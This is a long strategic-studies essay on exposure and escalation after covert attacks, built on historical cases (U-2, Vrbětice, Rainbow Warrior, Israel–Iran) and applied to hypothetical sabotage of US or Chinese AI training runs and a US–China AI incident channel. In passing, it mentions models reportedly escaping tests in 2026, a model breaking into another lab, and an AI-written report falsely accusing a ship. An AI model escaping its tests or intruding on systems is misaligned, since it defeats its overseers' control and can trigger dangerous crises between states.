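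But the Chinese public also hears the announcement. If public anger makes the leaders retaliate whenever they see more than a 20 per cent chance that the attacker has wider aims, the promise is not enough, because it leaves their estimate at 25 per cent. The attacker would need a signal that is harder to fake, such as visibly withdrawing the ships and aircraft it would use for a second strike. If only 10 per cent of attackers with wider aims would do that, and 90 per cent of those with limited aims, the estimate falls to about 4 per cent and the leaders hold back. An announcement therefore limits escalation only when it reassures the leaders more than it angers the public.

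An attacker today would have less time to explain itself than Israel had in 1981, when it could wait a day. A nuclear-armed state that detects incoming missiles may have only minutes to judge whether they carry nuclear warheads and whether its own nuclear forces are the target. An explanation after impact would come too late to affect that judgment. A warning before the attack would reduce confusion and let workers leave the building, but the developer could use the time to copy the model's weights to another site.

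An open attacker could easily announce terms, but the target would find them hard to accept. If the United States demanded that China stop all training runs above a certain size without accepting the same limit itself, Chinese leaders would probably see this as a demand for permanent inferiority, and they might prefer to fight. Covert attackers can convey terms too, by passing them on in private, as Chinese officials seem to have done over Taiwan in Geneva.

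The legal case would be weaker than Israel's, which convinced nobody on the Security Council. Training a model is not an armed attack, and a government would struggle to show that one was imminent while the model was unfinished. The United States and China can both veto Council resolutions, so neither could expect the Council to condemn the other as it condemned Israel. That would remove one of the peaceful responses that Iraq had.

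China could not deny a strike as Pakistan did in 2016, because satellite pictures would show the ruins. It could say that the strike had failed, which might be true if copies of the weights survived. But that claim would not guarantee restraint. A retired Pakistani general called the Balakot attack "a single unsuccessful airstrike", yet Pakistan had retaliated within a day.

In 2019, India could say that it was attacking a militant group and not the Pakistani state. A country that struck a leading national AI project could not make that distinction. If China followed Pakistan's example, it would hit one American data centre, announce that the two sides were even and stop. American leaders would have to accept the destruction of a site on their own soil, which Indian leaders did not have to do.

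Braut-Hegghammer's work also suggests a poor long-term result. She expects bombing to discourage states that have barely begun a nuclear program, to have mixed effects on those further along, and to risk speeding up the programs of those that have mastered the whole process. China and the United States both know how to build frontier models, so they most resemble the last group. The analogy is imperfect because AI developers depend on chips that they can't always replace quickly. But a government that had lost one data centre to an announced strike would have reason to hide and harden the next.

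## What happens when a covert operation is exposed

Exposure is the moment when a covert operation or its sponsor becomes known to an audience that did not know. One operation can be exposed several times. For example, engineers may find tampering in March, their government may trace it to the attacker in June, and a newspaper may print the story in September. Whoever finds out can decide when to tell others, a decision the attacker would have made itself if it had attacked openly.

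Cormac and Aldrich point out that most definitions of covert action don't specify how long the sponsor must stay hidden. In wartime, deniability may only need to last long enough to protect the agents. After the Second World War, a British cabinet secretary complained that peacetime operations had to stay deniable for far longer.

The pressure to respond depends partly on who reveals the operation.

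| Who reveals it | Likely motive | Effect on the pressure to respond |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's government | Winning support, or justifying a response it has already chosen | It can prepare first, but people will ask what it means to do |
| The attacker | Deterring others, or boasting | High, because a victim that does nothing seems to submit |
| A third state | Its own diplomacy | The victim loses control of the timing but can dispute the story |
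| A company | Warning customers or meeting a legal duty | Often low at first, because the damage becomes public before the culprit does |
| The press | News | Sudden, because both governments have to answer within hours |

The consequences also depend on who finds out. If only the victim's leaders do, the danger is secret retaliation, but the attacker's leaders may be in more trouble than the victim's if their own citizens find out.

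The timing of exposure affects what a response can achieve. If the operation is still running, the victim can demand that it stop. If it ended recently, the facts are often unclear, and voters may want someone punished before investigators know whom to blame. If it ended several years ago, the evidence is usually better and the public less angry, but retaliation can only punish or deter.

### The U-2 affair

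Starting in July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed the Soviet Union from about 21 kilometres up, where Soviet fighters couldn't reach them. Soviet radar tracked the planes from the start. Moscow sent protests but said little in public for nearly four years, because speaking out would have meant admitting that it couldn't shoot them down.

On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk. American officials assumed that the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was dead. NASA, the civilian space agency, announced that a weather research plane had gone missing over Turkey after its pilot reported oxygen trouble. On 5 May the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that his forces had shot down an American plane, but concealed the pilot's capture. American officials repeated the weather story with more detail, and a State Department spokesman insisted that no American plane had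 ever deliberately violated Soviet airspace. On 7 May Khrushchev revealed that Powers was alive and had confessed, and that Soviet investigators had recovered parts of the plane and its film.

Khrushchev also offered President Eisenhower a way to deny responsibility, saying he was willing to believe that the president had known nothing about the flight. The State Department partly accepted the offer, conceding that a spy flight had probably taken place but saying that nobody in Washington had authorised it. This suggested that the president did not control his own spies. On 11 May Eisenhower took responsibility and called such spying a distasteful but vital necessity.

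Five days later the two leaders met in Paris for a summit with Britain and France. Khrushchev demanded that Eisenhower condemn the flights, punish those responsible and promise not to repeat them. Eisenhower said he had stopped the flights but would not apologise. The summit collapsed before it reached its agenda, and Khrushchev withdrew an invitation for Eisenhower to visit the Soviet Union.

Soviet radar had followed another U-2 on 9 April, and Khrushchev had still planned to go to the Paris summit, so the flight alone can't explain why the summit collapsed. After 1 May he had a pilot and a wreck to show people, and he chose to show them before Eisenhower had admitted anything. Eisenhower's admission then made the quarrel personal, because Khrushchev could no longer blame the president's subordinates. A statement from the secretary of state on 9 May probably did as much harm, since it implied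 that the flights would continue.

The summit might have failed anyway, since Western leaders had signalled in April that they would concede little over Berlin, its main subject. Eisenhower's admission probably lost him whatever limited chance he had of saving it.

Khrushchev's position also suffered. In retirement he told an American doctor that he had never again been in full control after the shootdown. If he was right, the affair strengthened Soviet hawks, as Carson's theory predicts, although Khrushchev had made it public. Neither side went to war, even after a Soviet fighter shot down another American reconnaissance plane in July, over the Barents Sea, killing four of its crew.

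### The Vrbětice explosions

On 16 October 2014 an ammunition depot blew up near the Czech village of Vrbětice, killing two workers. A second store on the site exploded in December. For years the usual explanation was careless handling, a common cause of such disasters.

On 17 April 2021 Prime Minister Andrej Babiš said there was a well-founded suspicion that Russian military intelligence officers had been involved. Czech police were looking for two men who had travelled under the same false names as the suspects in the Skripal poisoning. Czechia expelled 18 Russian embassy staff, whom it identified as intelligence officers. Russia denied involvement and expelled 20 Czechs the next day. The Czech government then limited the Russian embassy in Prague to as many staff as its own embassy had in Moscow, and excluded Russia's state nuclear company from bidding to build a reactor. A few allies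 expelled Russian diplomats in solidarity.

This was a mild response to an attack that had killed two people on NATO territory. The delay of six and a half years surely helped to keep it mild, as did Russia's military strength. Babiš also played down the attack, saying at first that Russia had targeted an arms dealer's goods rather than the Czech state, though critics soon forced him to retract this. President Miloš Zeman said that the explosions might still have been an accident. In 2024 the police concluded that Russian military intelligence had caused them, but shelved the case because they couldn't reach the suspects.

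The damage to relations doesn't depend only on casualties. The U-2 flight killed nobody but wrecked a summit, while the Vrbětice explosions killed two people and led to expulsions. Khrushchev caught the United States spying two weeks before he was due to meet Eisenhower, and he led a superpower that could make demands.

### Deny, say nothing, blame a subordinate or admit

A denial is safest when it is short. NASA's story about oxygen trouble over Turkey gave Khrushchev specific claims to disprove, while Moscow's flat denial over Vrbětice gave the Czechs no new claims to disprove. Carson argues that even a denial nobody believes can reassure a rival. In Goddard's roundtable, Reiter asks why such a denial matters so much when everyone can see the truth. He compares it to a politician's supporters, who can look past a scandal as long as she keeps denying it, and thinks scholars have yet to explain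 the psychology.

An attacker can also refuse to comment. Cormac and Aldrich note that the CIA neither confirms nor denies its activities and that British ministers follow the same policy. The policy works only if a government applies it to everything, though Tony Blair joked in 2006 that his government never commented on intelligence matters "except when we want to, obviously". Alexandra Perina, a former State Department lawyer whom they quote, warns that denying some operations makes a refusal to comment on others sound slightly like a confession. If Washington denied five operations it had not carried out and declined to comment on a sixth, everyone would conclude that it was responsible for the sixth.

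Silence works particularly well for cyber operations. The victim may have only partial evidence. A denial could prompt it to publish that evidence, and an admission would supply what is missing. Refusing to comment also leaves other rivals unsure what the suspected state can do. But silence helps most when the victim wants to stay quiet too. In February 2018 dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria, and Cormac and Aldrich credit non-acknowledgement with helping to defuse the crisis.

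After an operation is exposed, a government can admit it and still protect its leader by blaming a subordinate. In July 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in a New Zealand harbour, killing a photographer. France denied involvement for more than two months. Then the defence minister resigned, the government dismissed the head of its foreign intelligence service, and the prime minister admitted that the agents had acted on orders. France later apologised and paid compensation. President François Mitterrand stayed in office. The intelligence chief's written account, which said that Mitterrand had approved the operation, did not reach the press until 2005.

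New Zealand could accept this settlement because it did not fear another French attack. A nuclear rival might find it more alarming to hear that a government had lost control of its saboteurs, which may be why Eisenhower rejected the excuse.

An attacker that admits to an operation can at least promise to stop. Eisenhower met the most practical of Khrushchev's demands when he announced that he had ended the U-2 flights, but the Paris summit still collapsed.

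### Three different dangers

Exposure can revive the public pressure that secrecy was meant to remove. If the victim's leaders knew about the operation and kept quiet, the pressure may be greater than after an open attack, because people learn about both the harm and the concealment. After Khrushchev displayed the wreck of the U-2, Soviet critics could ask why he had tolerated such flights for four years.

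The victim may also fear that the intrusion it has found is part of a wider campaign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials see an 80 per cent chance that a rival would attack one AI project and a 20 per cent chance that it would attack ten. Their engineers have a 10 per cent chance of finding any given intrusion. The chance of finding exactly one is then 10 per cent if there is one intrusion, and 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent, if there are ten. Having found one, the officials should raise their estimate of a wider campaign from 20 to about 49 per cent.

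A thorough search can lower that figure again. If the search has a 50 per cent chance of finding each remaining intrusion but finds none, the chance of a ten-project campaign falls to well under 1 per cent. This assumes that missing one intrusion doesn't make the search more likely to miss the others. An attacker who used the same trick everywhere might escape the whole search, and engineers who know this will be harder to reassure.

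Exposure can also damage trust in the other side's earlier restraint. Khrushchev had told his colleagues and the Soviet public that Eisenhower wanted peace, so the U-2 flight made him look foolish. Exposure can lead people to suspect that past accidents were sabotage, too. Within two weeks of the Czech announcement about Vrbětice, Bulgarian prosecutors said they were examining possible Russian links to four explosions at arms depots in Bulgaria.

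Refusing to admit anything in public can ease the pressure on the victim's leaders, but it doesn't show them how far the operation reached. Only the attacker could tell them that, and they would have good reason to doubt what it said. The attacker's best course is probably to say nothing in public, stop the operation, and tell the victim's leaders privately what the operation did and didn't affect. Few governments would want to tell them, because doing so would reveal their methods and amount to a confession.

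### What past exposures can and can't tell us

Many exposed operations have brought no large retaliation. The discovery of Stuxnet in 2010 did not start a war, and neither did the exposure of SolarWinds or Volt Typhoon. This counts in favour of covert action, and it is also relevant to the prediction that better communications technology will make governments give it up. Cormac and Aldrich attribute that prediction to several scholars, including Michael Joseph and Michael Poznansky. They object that these scholars' work on the harms of exposure treats secrecy as more or less all or nothing, when many operations have carried on half exposed.

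Exposure has occasionally led to war. In 1914 Austria-Hungary traced help for the assassins of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to Serbian officers, and declared war on Serbia a month after the killing. Serbia's government had probably not ordered the assassination. Many Austrian leaders already wanted a war, so the exposure was as much a pretext as a cause, but it shows that a government can use a covert operation as a pretext even if the other state's government never authorised it.

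A run of peaceful outcomes is also weaker evidence than it seems. The earlier comparison of covert and open attacks used an assumed 20 per cent chance of serious escalation after public exposure. If that figure were right, ten exposures would all pass without serious escalation about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). So even ten close precedents that ended peacefully would not rule out a 20 per cent risk, and nobody has ten cases in which one nuclear power ruined another's most important technical project.

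The known cases are a biased sample, too. In Goddard's roundtable, Reiter warns that evidence is likely to be thinner for newer and smaller interventions and for those of authoritarian governments. He cites a finding that authoritarian states are better at hiding terrorist attacks on their own soil, which can mislead researchers who compare them with democracies. Secret retaliation also goes uncounted, so an exposure that seems to have led to nothing may have led to a reply that nobody has found. Attackers presumably avoid operations for which they expect severe punishment. A victim that chooses when to expose an operation, as Czechia did, can wait until it is ready to respond calmly.

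Cormac and Aldrich also argue that when people know a state acts covertly but not when or where, rumours multiply, and the resulting tension may make conflict more likely in the long run. They give the example of Iraq after 2003, where many people believed that the CIA had paid looters to steal hospital equipment.

### A training run sabotaged for months

Suppose a Chinese laboratory finds in June that someone has been interfering with its main training run since January. Nobody has died, and there is no visible damage to film. If the laboratory tells only the government, public pressure is low, and Beijing has time to investigate and choose its reply.

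The victim would fear a larger operation much more than after Vrbětice, where investigators could count the ammunition depots that had exploded. Engineers would have to ask whether earlier disappointing results had the same cause. Five months of hidden access also looks more deliberate than a single break-in, so an attacker would struggle to present it as a warning or a mistake.

The damage to trust would depend on what the two governments had been doing between the operation and its exposure. If American officials had been discussing AI safety with their Chinese counterparts, Beijing could conclude that the talks had been cover for the sabotage. Chinese officials who had argued for talks would lose influence, much as Khrushchev thought he had after the U-2 incident in 1960.

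Washington might then be tempted to repeat NASA's mistake by claiming that an American company's model had escaped from a test, as several did in 2026. China could announce the break-in, wait for a detailed explanation, and only then publish logs showing months of careful human direction. The false story would also give Beijing less reason to believe the next American company that reported a genuine accident.

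If the interference was still going on when the laboratory found it, the two governments would have something to negotiate. China could privately demand that it stop, then check whether activity had ceased on the systems it was watching. That would give China more than Khrushchev got after the U-2 flight, when he demanded an apology and never received one. If the training run had already failed, China could only punish the attack or accept the loss.

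### The US–China channel for AI incidents

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a channel that might help in such a crisis. The American statement refers to "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Donald Trump's preferred term, super intelligence. The Chinese statement uses "AI incidents" but is otherwise almost the same (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

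Neither the US nor China explained what counts as an incident for their alert channel, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear how serious an incident would have to be or what each side would tell the other. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the wider AI dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Two days later the channel was still under development, and EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* described its subject as serious incidents involving each country's own models. On that description, a state whose model had been sabotaged would be the one to raise the alert, and the state it alerted would be its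 main suspect.

The channel is better suited to accidents. If an American company's model broke into a Chinese laboratory during a test, Washington could tell Beijing before the Chinese discovered the break-in. Beijing would be more likely to believe an early warning than a later excuse, because a saboteur would have no reason to reveal the break-in. OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into, which could be a long time for two governments that suspected each other of sabotage.

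Researchers who favour such a channel have mostly wanted to keep sabotage out of it. After the leaders' earlier summit in May, Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposed a voluntary system, run by civilian agencies, for sharing facts about malfunctions, theft by third parties and loss of control. Clearly hostile incidents that one side attributes to a state would be handled elsewhere, and neither side could use the channel to argue about attribution. The proposal's definition of an incident also excludes gradual declines in a model's performance. All these rules would exclude a training run that a foreign state had quietly spoiled for months.

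This design suits its modest purpose, since officials might stop answering a line that carried accusations. But it leaves a gap at the start of an investigation, when engineers know only that a model is behaving strangely. The victim could still use the channel then to ask whether the other side knew of a stray test. A guilty government would take a risk by lying, because the victim might later disprove its answer.

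Officials also have to answer when the other side calls. Karson and Koh record that Beijing did not answer American calls after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The existing line between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice. Karson and Koh recommend regular exchanges over the new channel in quiet times, so that it is already in use when a crisis comes.

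One encouraging precedent dates from 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese army feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley allegedly used the military line to promise his counterpart a warning before any strike. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, uses this example to argue for hotlines, but accepts that their value is hard to judge, because most crisis messages are secret and nobody can rerun a crisis without the hotline. Milley was also offering reassurance about an attack that the United States was not planning, which is much easier than offering it about an operation that has already happened.

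A quick call between governments may help most when the alarm is false. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) retells a CNN account of an American military analyst who used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The report falsely claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the US military prepared to intercept the ship by force. An AI-written report could as easily blame the wrong country for a failed training run. China would deny such a charge whether or not it was true, so a call would help only if it provided facts that the other side could check.

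Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue that could supply such facts. The two governments would agree on definitions, arrange notifications, and review incidents together afterwards. A joint review might explain an accidental break-in within weeks. After deliberate sabotage, the attacker would have to falsify its records or refuse to show them, and the victim would learn something from a refusal. But each government would have to show a competitor some of its most sensitive systems. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe a relationship already strained by rivalry and accusations of AI theft.

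A government that wanted to admit sabotage and promise to stop would probably avoid the channel, because technical staff on both sides would read the message and might leak it. A senior official speaking to a few counterparts, as the Chinese did in Geneva, would leave less of a written record, though the Geneva conversation still leaked.

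## Israel and Iran: from deniable sabotage to open war

Israel's campaign against Iran's nuclear program is the longest known attempt to hold back a rival's strategic technology by sabotage. Assassins killed the first nuclear scientist in January 2010, around the time that Stuxnet was breaking centrifuges at Natanz, yet the two states did not openly attack each other until April 2024. Since then they have exchanged fire twice and fought two wars. The first fourteen years can be cited as evidence that deniable attacks keep a conflict small, although the open fighting that followed can be cited against that view.

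### The deniable years

ProPublica, an American news organisation, interviewed ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials about the campaign. They said Israel killed at least four scientists between 2010 and 2012 and narrowly failed to kill another, aiming to deprive Iran of their expertise and discourage promising scientists from weapons work. The table lists what each side said and did about these killings and the later covert attacks.

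| Attack | Who knew | What Israel admitted | How Iran described the damage | How Iran replied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killings of scientists, 2010–12 | The public knew of the deaths, and most people suspected Israel | Nothing | Called the dead martyrs and promised that their work would go on | Bomb attacks on Israeli diplomats in 2012, which it denied |
| Theft of nuclear records, January 2018 | A few officials, until Israel announced it | The theft, three months later | Called the documents fake, though its president admitted the theft in 2021 | No known attack |
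| Explosion at a Natanz centrifuge workshop, July 2020 | The public, within hours | Nothing | First a damaged shed, then serious damage that would slow its work | Began a replacement inside a mountain |
| Killing of the physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, November 2020 | The public, within hours | Nothing | Praised him as a leading defence scientist | A law ordering more enrichment and fewer inspections |
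| Explosion at Natanz, April 2021 | The public, within hours | Nothing officially, though Israeli media credited the Mossad | First an electrical fault, then "nuclear terrorism" | Enrichment to 60 per cent within a week |
| Attacks on ships, 2019–21 | At first mainly the two governments | Nothing in public | Said little until newspapers reported the attacks | Attacks on Israeli-linked ships, which it denied |

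The theft of the records is the exception in the third column. Agents broke into a Tehran warehouse, cut open the safes and took about half a tonne of papers and computer disks. Benjamin Netanyahu, then prime minister, displayed them at a press conference and said that they proved Iran had lied about its nuclear aims. He also told his audience to remember Fakhrizadeh's name. Hiding the operation would have defeated its purpose, which was to persuade foreign governments, above all the American one. Eight days after the press conference, Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear agreement.

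The attacks on shipping came closest to real secrecy. In March 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Israel had hit at least a dozen ships bound for Syria since late 2019, most of them carrying Iranian oil. Iran had its own reason to keep quiet, because the cargoes broke sanctions. By then Israeli-owned ships were coming under attack too, and in July 2021 a drone killed two crew members on a tanker managed by an Israeli billionaire's company. Israel, Britain and the United States blamed Iran, which denied responsibility.

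Most of the other attacks became public immediately, and Iran's government publicly blamed Israel for them. They are a better test of non-acknowledgement than of secrecy, because Iranian leaders faced whatever anger the attacks caused and still didn't attack Israel openly. The Nation (2024) attributes this "strategic patience" to weakness. Iran feared an open war it could not win and believed its position would improve with time. The same explanation applies to Assad's restraint in 2007.

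Iran hit back through allied militias. In July 2012 a bomb killed five Israeli tourists and their driver in Burgas, Bulgaria, and the Bulgarian government blamed Hezbollah. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes these militias as one of three pillars of Iran's security, alongside its missiles and its ability to build a nuclear bomb. The militias let Iran strike its enemies while denying involvement. For more than a decade, both countries had deniable ways to hurt each other.

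Iran's most important long-term response was to enrich uranium to higher levels. The law passed after Fakhrizadeh's killing led Iran to start enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021, and after the explosion in April it went to 60 per cent. Bombs need about 90 per cent, but reaching 60 per cent takes nearly all of the work. Sabotage was not the only cause, because Iran had been breaking the limits of the 2015 agreement since 2019 in response to Trump's withdrawal and renewed sanctions. Still, twice within six months, Iranian leaders used an attack meant to delay the program as an occasion to speed it up.

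### The first open exchanges

On 1 April 2024 an air strike on Iran's diplomatic compound in Damascus killed seven Revolutionary Guards officers. Israel did not claim the strike, and American officials repeatedly said that they had received no warning, according to UnHerd. Iran's leaders publicly promised a firm response, which made it hard for them to do nothing.

Iran replied on the night of 13 April with its first direct attack on Israel from Iranian territory. The Daily Wire's *Inside Israel's High-Stakes Fight From October 7 To The Heart Of Tehran* counts more than 110 ballistic missiles, some 170 drones and dozens of cruise missiles. Israel and its partners shot down nearly all of them. Iran acknowledged the attack immediately, and its foreign minister confirmed that it had kept the United States and neighbouring countries informed. Stimson Center's *Iran Limited Response Pleases Hardliners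 and Used Channels With the US* interprets the heavy use of slow drones as a sign that the attack was calculated. A Carnegie Endowment analysis concluded that Iran had wanted to restore deterrence but had instead opened the way to further escalation.

Israel responded quietly on 19 April, attacking a site in Isfahan province and, as usual, not taking responsibility. The energy newsletter MEES notes that American defence sources disclosed the strike to the media, while an unnamed Israeli security official told The Jerusalem Post that Israel had retaliated "where they were attacked". Iranian officials spoke of a few small drones that had done no damage, and the exchange ended. This episode comes closest in the conflict to Carson's tacit collusion, because both governments played down a strike that was publicly known.

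The pause lasted only a few months. On 31 July 2024 a bomb in Tehran killed Ismail Haniyeh, the political leader of Hamas, the Palestinian group that had attacked Israel in October 2023. Israel did not admit killing him until December. Iran did not retaliate until 1 October, when it fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel. By then Israel had also killed Hezbollah's leader in Beirut. On 26 October Israeli aircraft hit air defences and missile factories in Iran, and this time Israel's military announced the attack and said when it was over. Iran called the damage limited, admitted that soldiers had died and promised to respond, but had not done so when the next war began.

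Iran answered an unclaimed strike in Damascus with hundreds of missiles and drones, but did not respond to an announced strike on its own territory in October. Whether Israel admitted an attack therefore can't have decided Iran's reply. Iran had just lost much of its air defence in October, which better explains its restraint than anything the Israeli army announced.

### Two wars

The Irish Times (2025) reports that Israel decided in November 2024 that covert operations were no longer enough and that it would attack Iran the following year. On 13 June 2025, its aircraft began bombing nuclear plants, missile sites and the homes of commanders and scientists. About 70 agents recruited in Iran and neighbouring countries attacked air defences and missile launchers from inside Iran. Officials who spoke to ProPublica called these raids pivotal, since Israel lost no planes. They estimated that the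 campaign destroyed half of Iran's 3,000 ballistic missiles and 80 per cent of its launchers.

The Mossad had spent some fifteen years recruiting such agents for deniable work. Schram treats sabotage as a substitute for preventive war, but the agents and access a state builds up for sabotage can also make a war easier to start. A victim that finds an intruder may therefore be right to fear preparation for something larger.

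Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities throughout the war. On 22 June American bombers hit nuclear sites at Isfahan, the enrichment plant at Natanz and another inside a mountain at Fordo. Trump announced the attack within hours. Iran retaliated the next day by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, but it gave warning first and nobody there died. A ceasefire followed on 24 June, by which time the war had killed more than 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel. *Israel–Iran War*, published by the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, argues that Iran held back to contain the conflict. RUSI attributes the end of the fighting to strategic worries on each side.

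The second war started on 28 February 2026, during negotiations over the nuclear program. American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, and Trump said he wanted to change the regime. Iran attacked Israel, American bases and the Gulf monarchies, including the Amazon data centres there, and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

The United States acknowledged both of its attacks on Iran, but Iran responded differently to each. In June 2025 the United States bombed three nuclear sites and said that it was finished, and Iran's reply was limited. In February 2026 it killed Iran's head of state and announced that it wanted the regime gone, and Iran retaliated across the region. Acknowledgement helped to limit the first conflict only because Iran's rulers could survive both the declared American aim and the conduct that accompanied it.

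The conflict has not ended. A ceasefire in April and a memorandum signed in June stopped most of the fighting, but the truce collapsed on 8 July. Six days later Trump reimposed a naval blockade and ordered new strikes, and Iran sent drones against American bases (The Straits Times, *Trump resumes Iran port blockade and threatens strikes on energy targets*, 2026). In August, Brest's *Trump indicates US won't seek MOU extension after expiration* (2026) reported that Trump did not expect to extend the memorandum. On 8 November he called fresh attacks highly unlikely as long as talks made progress, though both countries were reporting hits on shipping (Reuters, *Trump says he is highly unlikely to order Iran strikes*, 2026). On 4 December he warned of further military action "very quickly, very soon" (The New Indian Express, *We can finish them off whenever we want*, 2026).

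### What the bombing did to the nuclear program

Officials disagreed about the effect of the June 2025 strikes almost as soon as they were over.

| Who | Assessment of the June 2025 strikes |
|---|---|
| Donald Trump | They "obliterated" the program |
| A leaked early report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency | A delay of a few months |
| The Pentagon's spokesman, in July 2025 | A delay of one to two years, probably nearer two |
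| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | A delay of many years |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months |
| Iran's foreign minister | Serious damage |
| Ali Khamenei | The United States had achieved nothing significant |

Some of these claims are compatible. Grossi was talking about getting a few groups of centrifuges running, which is much easier than rebuilding an industry or producing a weapon. The intelligence report was a first judgement made within days, and the politicians had obvious reasons to claim success or deny failure. The Pentagon's figure is probably the most useful of the American ones because it came later and covered the whole program, though the Pentagon's spokesman was also defending the operation.

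Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) states that the campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one, at Isfahan. Iran had declared that plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing started. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

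Inspectors also could not check the uranium. Before the June war Iran had roughly 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In July 2026 Grossi told the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026), that he believed the enriched uranium was still at Iran's nuclear sites. By September he was saying that his agency had been completely blind to the program for more than a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*.

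The damage from the 2026 strikes is even harder to estimate. American and Israeli forces hit Natanz again, and Israel said it had destroyed a secret underground weapons site, but Iran has not let inspectors return to the sites bombed in 2025, so outsiders have no reliable baseline for measuring new damage. American statements and demands suggest that a good deal of the program survived. Trump said in February 2026 that Iran had restarted the program he had called obliterated. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that the draft memorandum in June would have required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, which Washington would have had little reason to demand if the bombing had eliminated it.

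Open attack probably delayed Iran's nuclear program longer than any single act of sabotage, but it left outsiders knowing less about the program. The United States and Israel went back to war after eight months, although the Pentagon thought it had gained one to two years. They had other aims in 2026, but their early return suggests that they did not trust the delay to keep them safe until 2027.

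### Did sabotage postpone the war, cause it or neither?

Covert action may have postponed war for more than a decade. Obama's fear that Israel would bomb Iran if Stuxnet failed is good evidence for this, since it shows that he was using sabotage to hold Israel back. But Israel had other reasons to wait. According to ProPublica, Israeli leaders repeatedly planned to bomb the nuclear sites and drew back under pressure from American presidents. Hezbollah also had tens of thousands of missiles in Lebanon, enough to overwhelm Israel's defences, and the 2015 agreement capped Iran's enrichment for several years.

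Israeli cabinet minutes from 2010 to 2012 would help to show how much sabotage contributed to Israel's decision not to bomb Iran. Covert action deserves the credit if ministers voted against bombing because the Mossad had shown them that Iran's nuclear program was falling behind schedule. If they talked mainly about Washington and Hezbollah, then those concerns, rather than sabotage, held Israel back.

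Another reading is that sabotage led to war because it failed. By October 2023, after thirteen years of killings and explosions, Iran could enrich enough uranium for a first bomb within weeks. The Irish Times links Israel's decision of November 2024 to signs that Iran was moving towards a weapon. According to leaked transcripts quoted in Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Strikes Iran*, Netanyahu told ministers before the June war that "if we don't act, we simply won't be here." A leader who wanted his cabinet to vote for war would say that regardless, but Netanyahu may well have believed it.

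The dates fit this reading less well. According to ProPublica, Israel's armed forces began planning the bombing campaign in mid-2024, some months before the decision that The Irish Times describes. Iran had also been enriching uranium to 60 per cent since April 2021, so sabotage had visibly failed long before Israel went to war. That delay is only weak evidence against this reading, because even if the failure gave Israel a 25 per cent chance of attacking in any given year, three years would still pass without a war about 42 per cent of the time (0.75³). Better evidence would come from Iranian records from the autumn of 2024 and the intelligence that Israel held then, particularly on whether Tehran had decided to build a bomb.

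The remaining explanation is that the war had causes other than the sabotage. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Israel crippled Hezbollah and wrecked Iran's air defences, and Trump won the US presidential election. Hudson Institute's *How Israel's Operation Rising Lion Dismantled Iran from Within* adds the fall of Assad, on whom Iran had relied for more than a decade. According to The Daily Wire's extract, Iran's missiles did more than its nuclear work to bring about open war. Israeli officials told ProPublica that Trump's victory and Hezbollah's weakness had created an opportunity to attack.

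*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* offers the best evidence for this view, though its subject is whether being close to a bomb protects a country. It argues that in the first six months after October 2023, Iran's ability to build a weapon, which Iranian officials discussed openly, probably helped discourage a stronger American response to attacks by Iran's allies. As those allies and Iran's conventional forces weakened during 2024, its leaders came to see the program as a vulnerability, quietly moved closer to a weapon and tried to reduce tensions. Much the same program that had deterred an attack early on therefore attracted one once the rest of Iran's defences had gone.

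The regional war is therefore the best explanation of why Israel attacked in 2025 and not in 2021 or 2022. The nuclear program still explains why Israel used the opportunity the way it did. An Israeli plan from before October 2023 that set a date for an attack would change this judgement, because it would mean that war was coming anyway. Sabotage also deserves less credit for postponing the war, since it had not been affecting most of what changed just before the war began.

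### Did Israeli openness wear the restraint away?

Israel became less discreet over the years. Netanyahu displayed the stolen records in 2018. In June 2021 Yossi Cohen, who had just stepped down as head of the Mossad, described the raid on television and hinted that Israel was responsible for the explosion at Natanz. In December 2023 Naftali Bennett, a former prime minister, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that Israel had attacked a drone base in Iran in 2022. Carson's theory implies that such boasts are dangerous because they make a victim's restraint look like submission.

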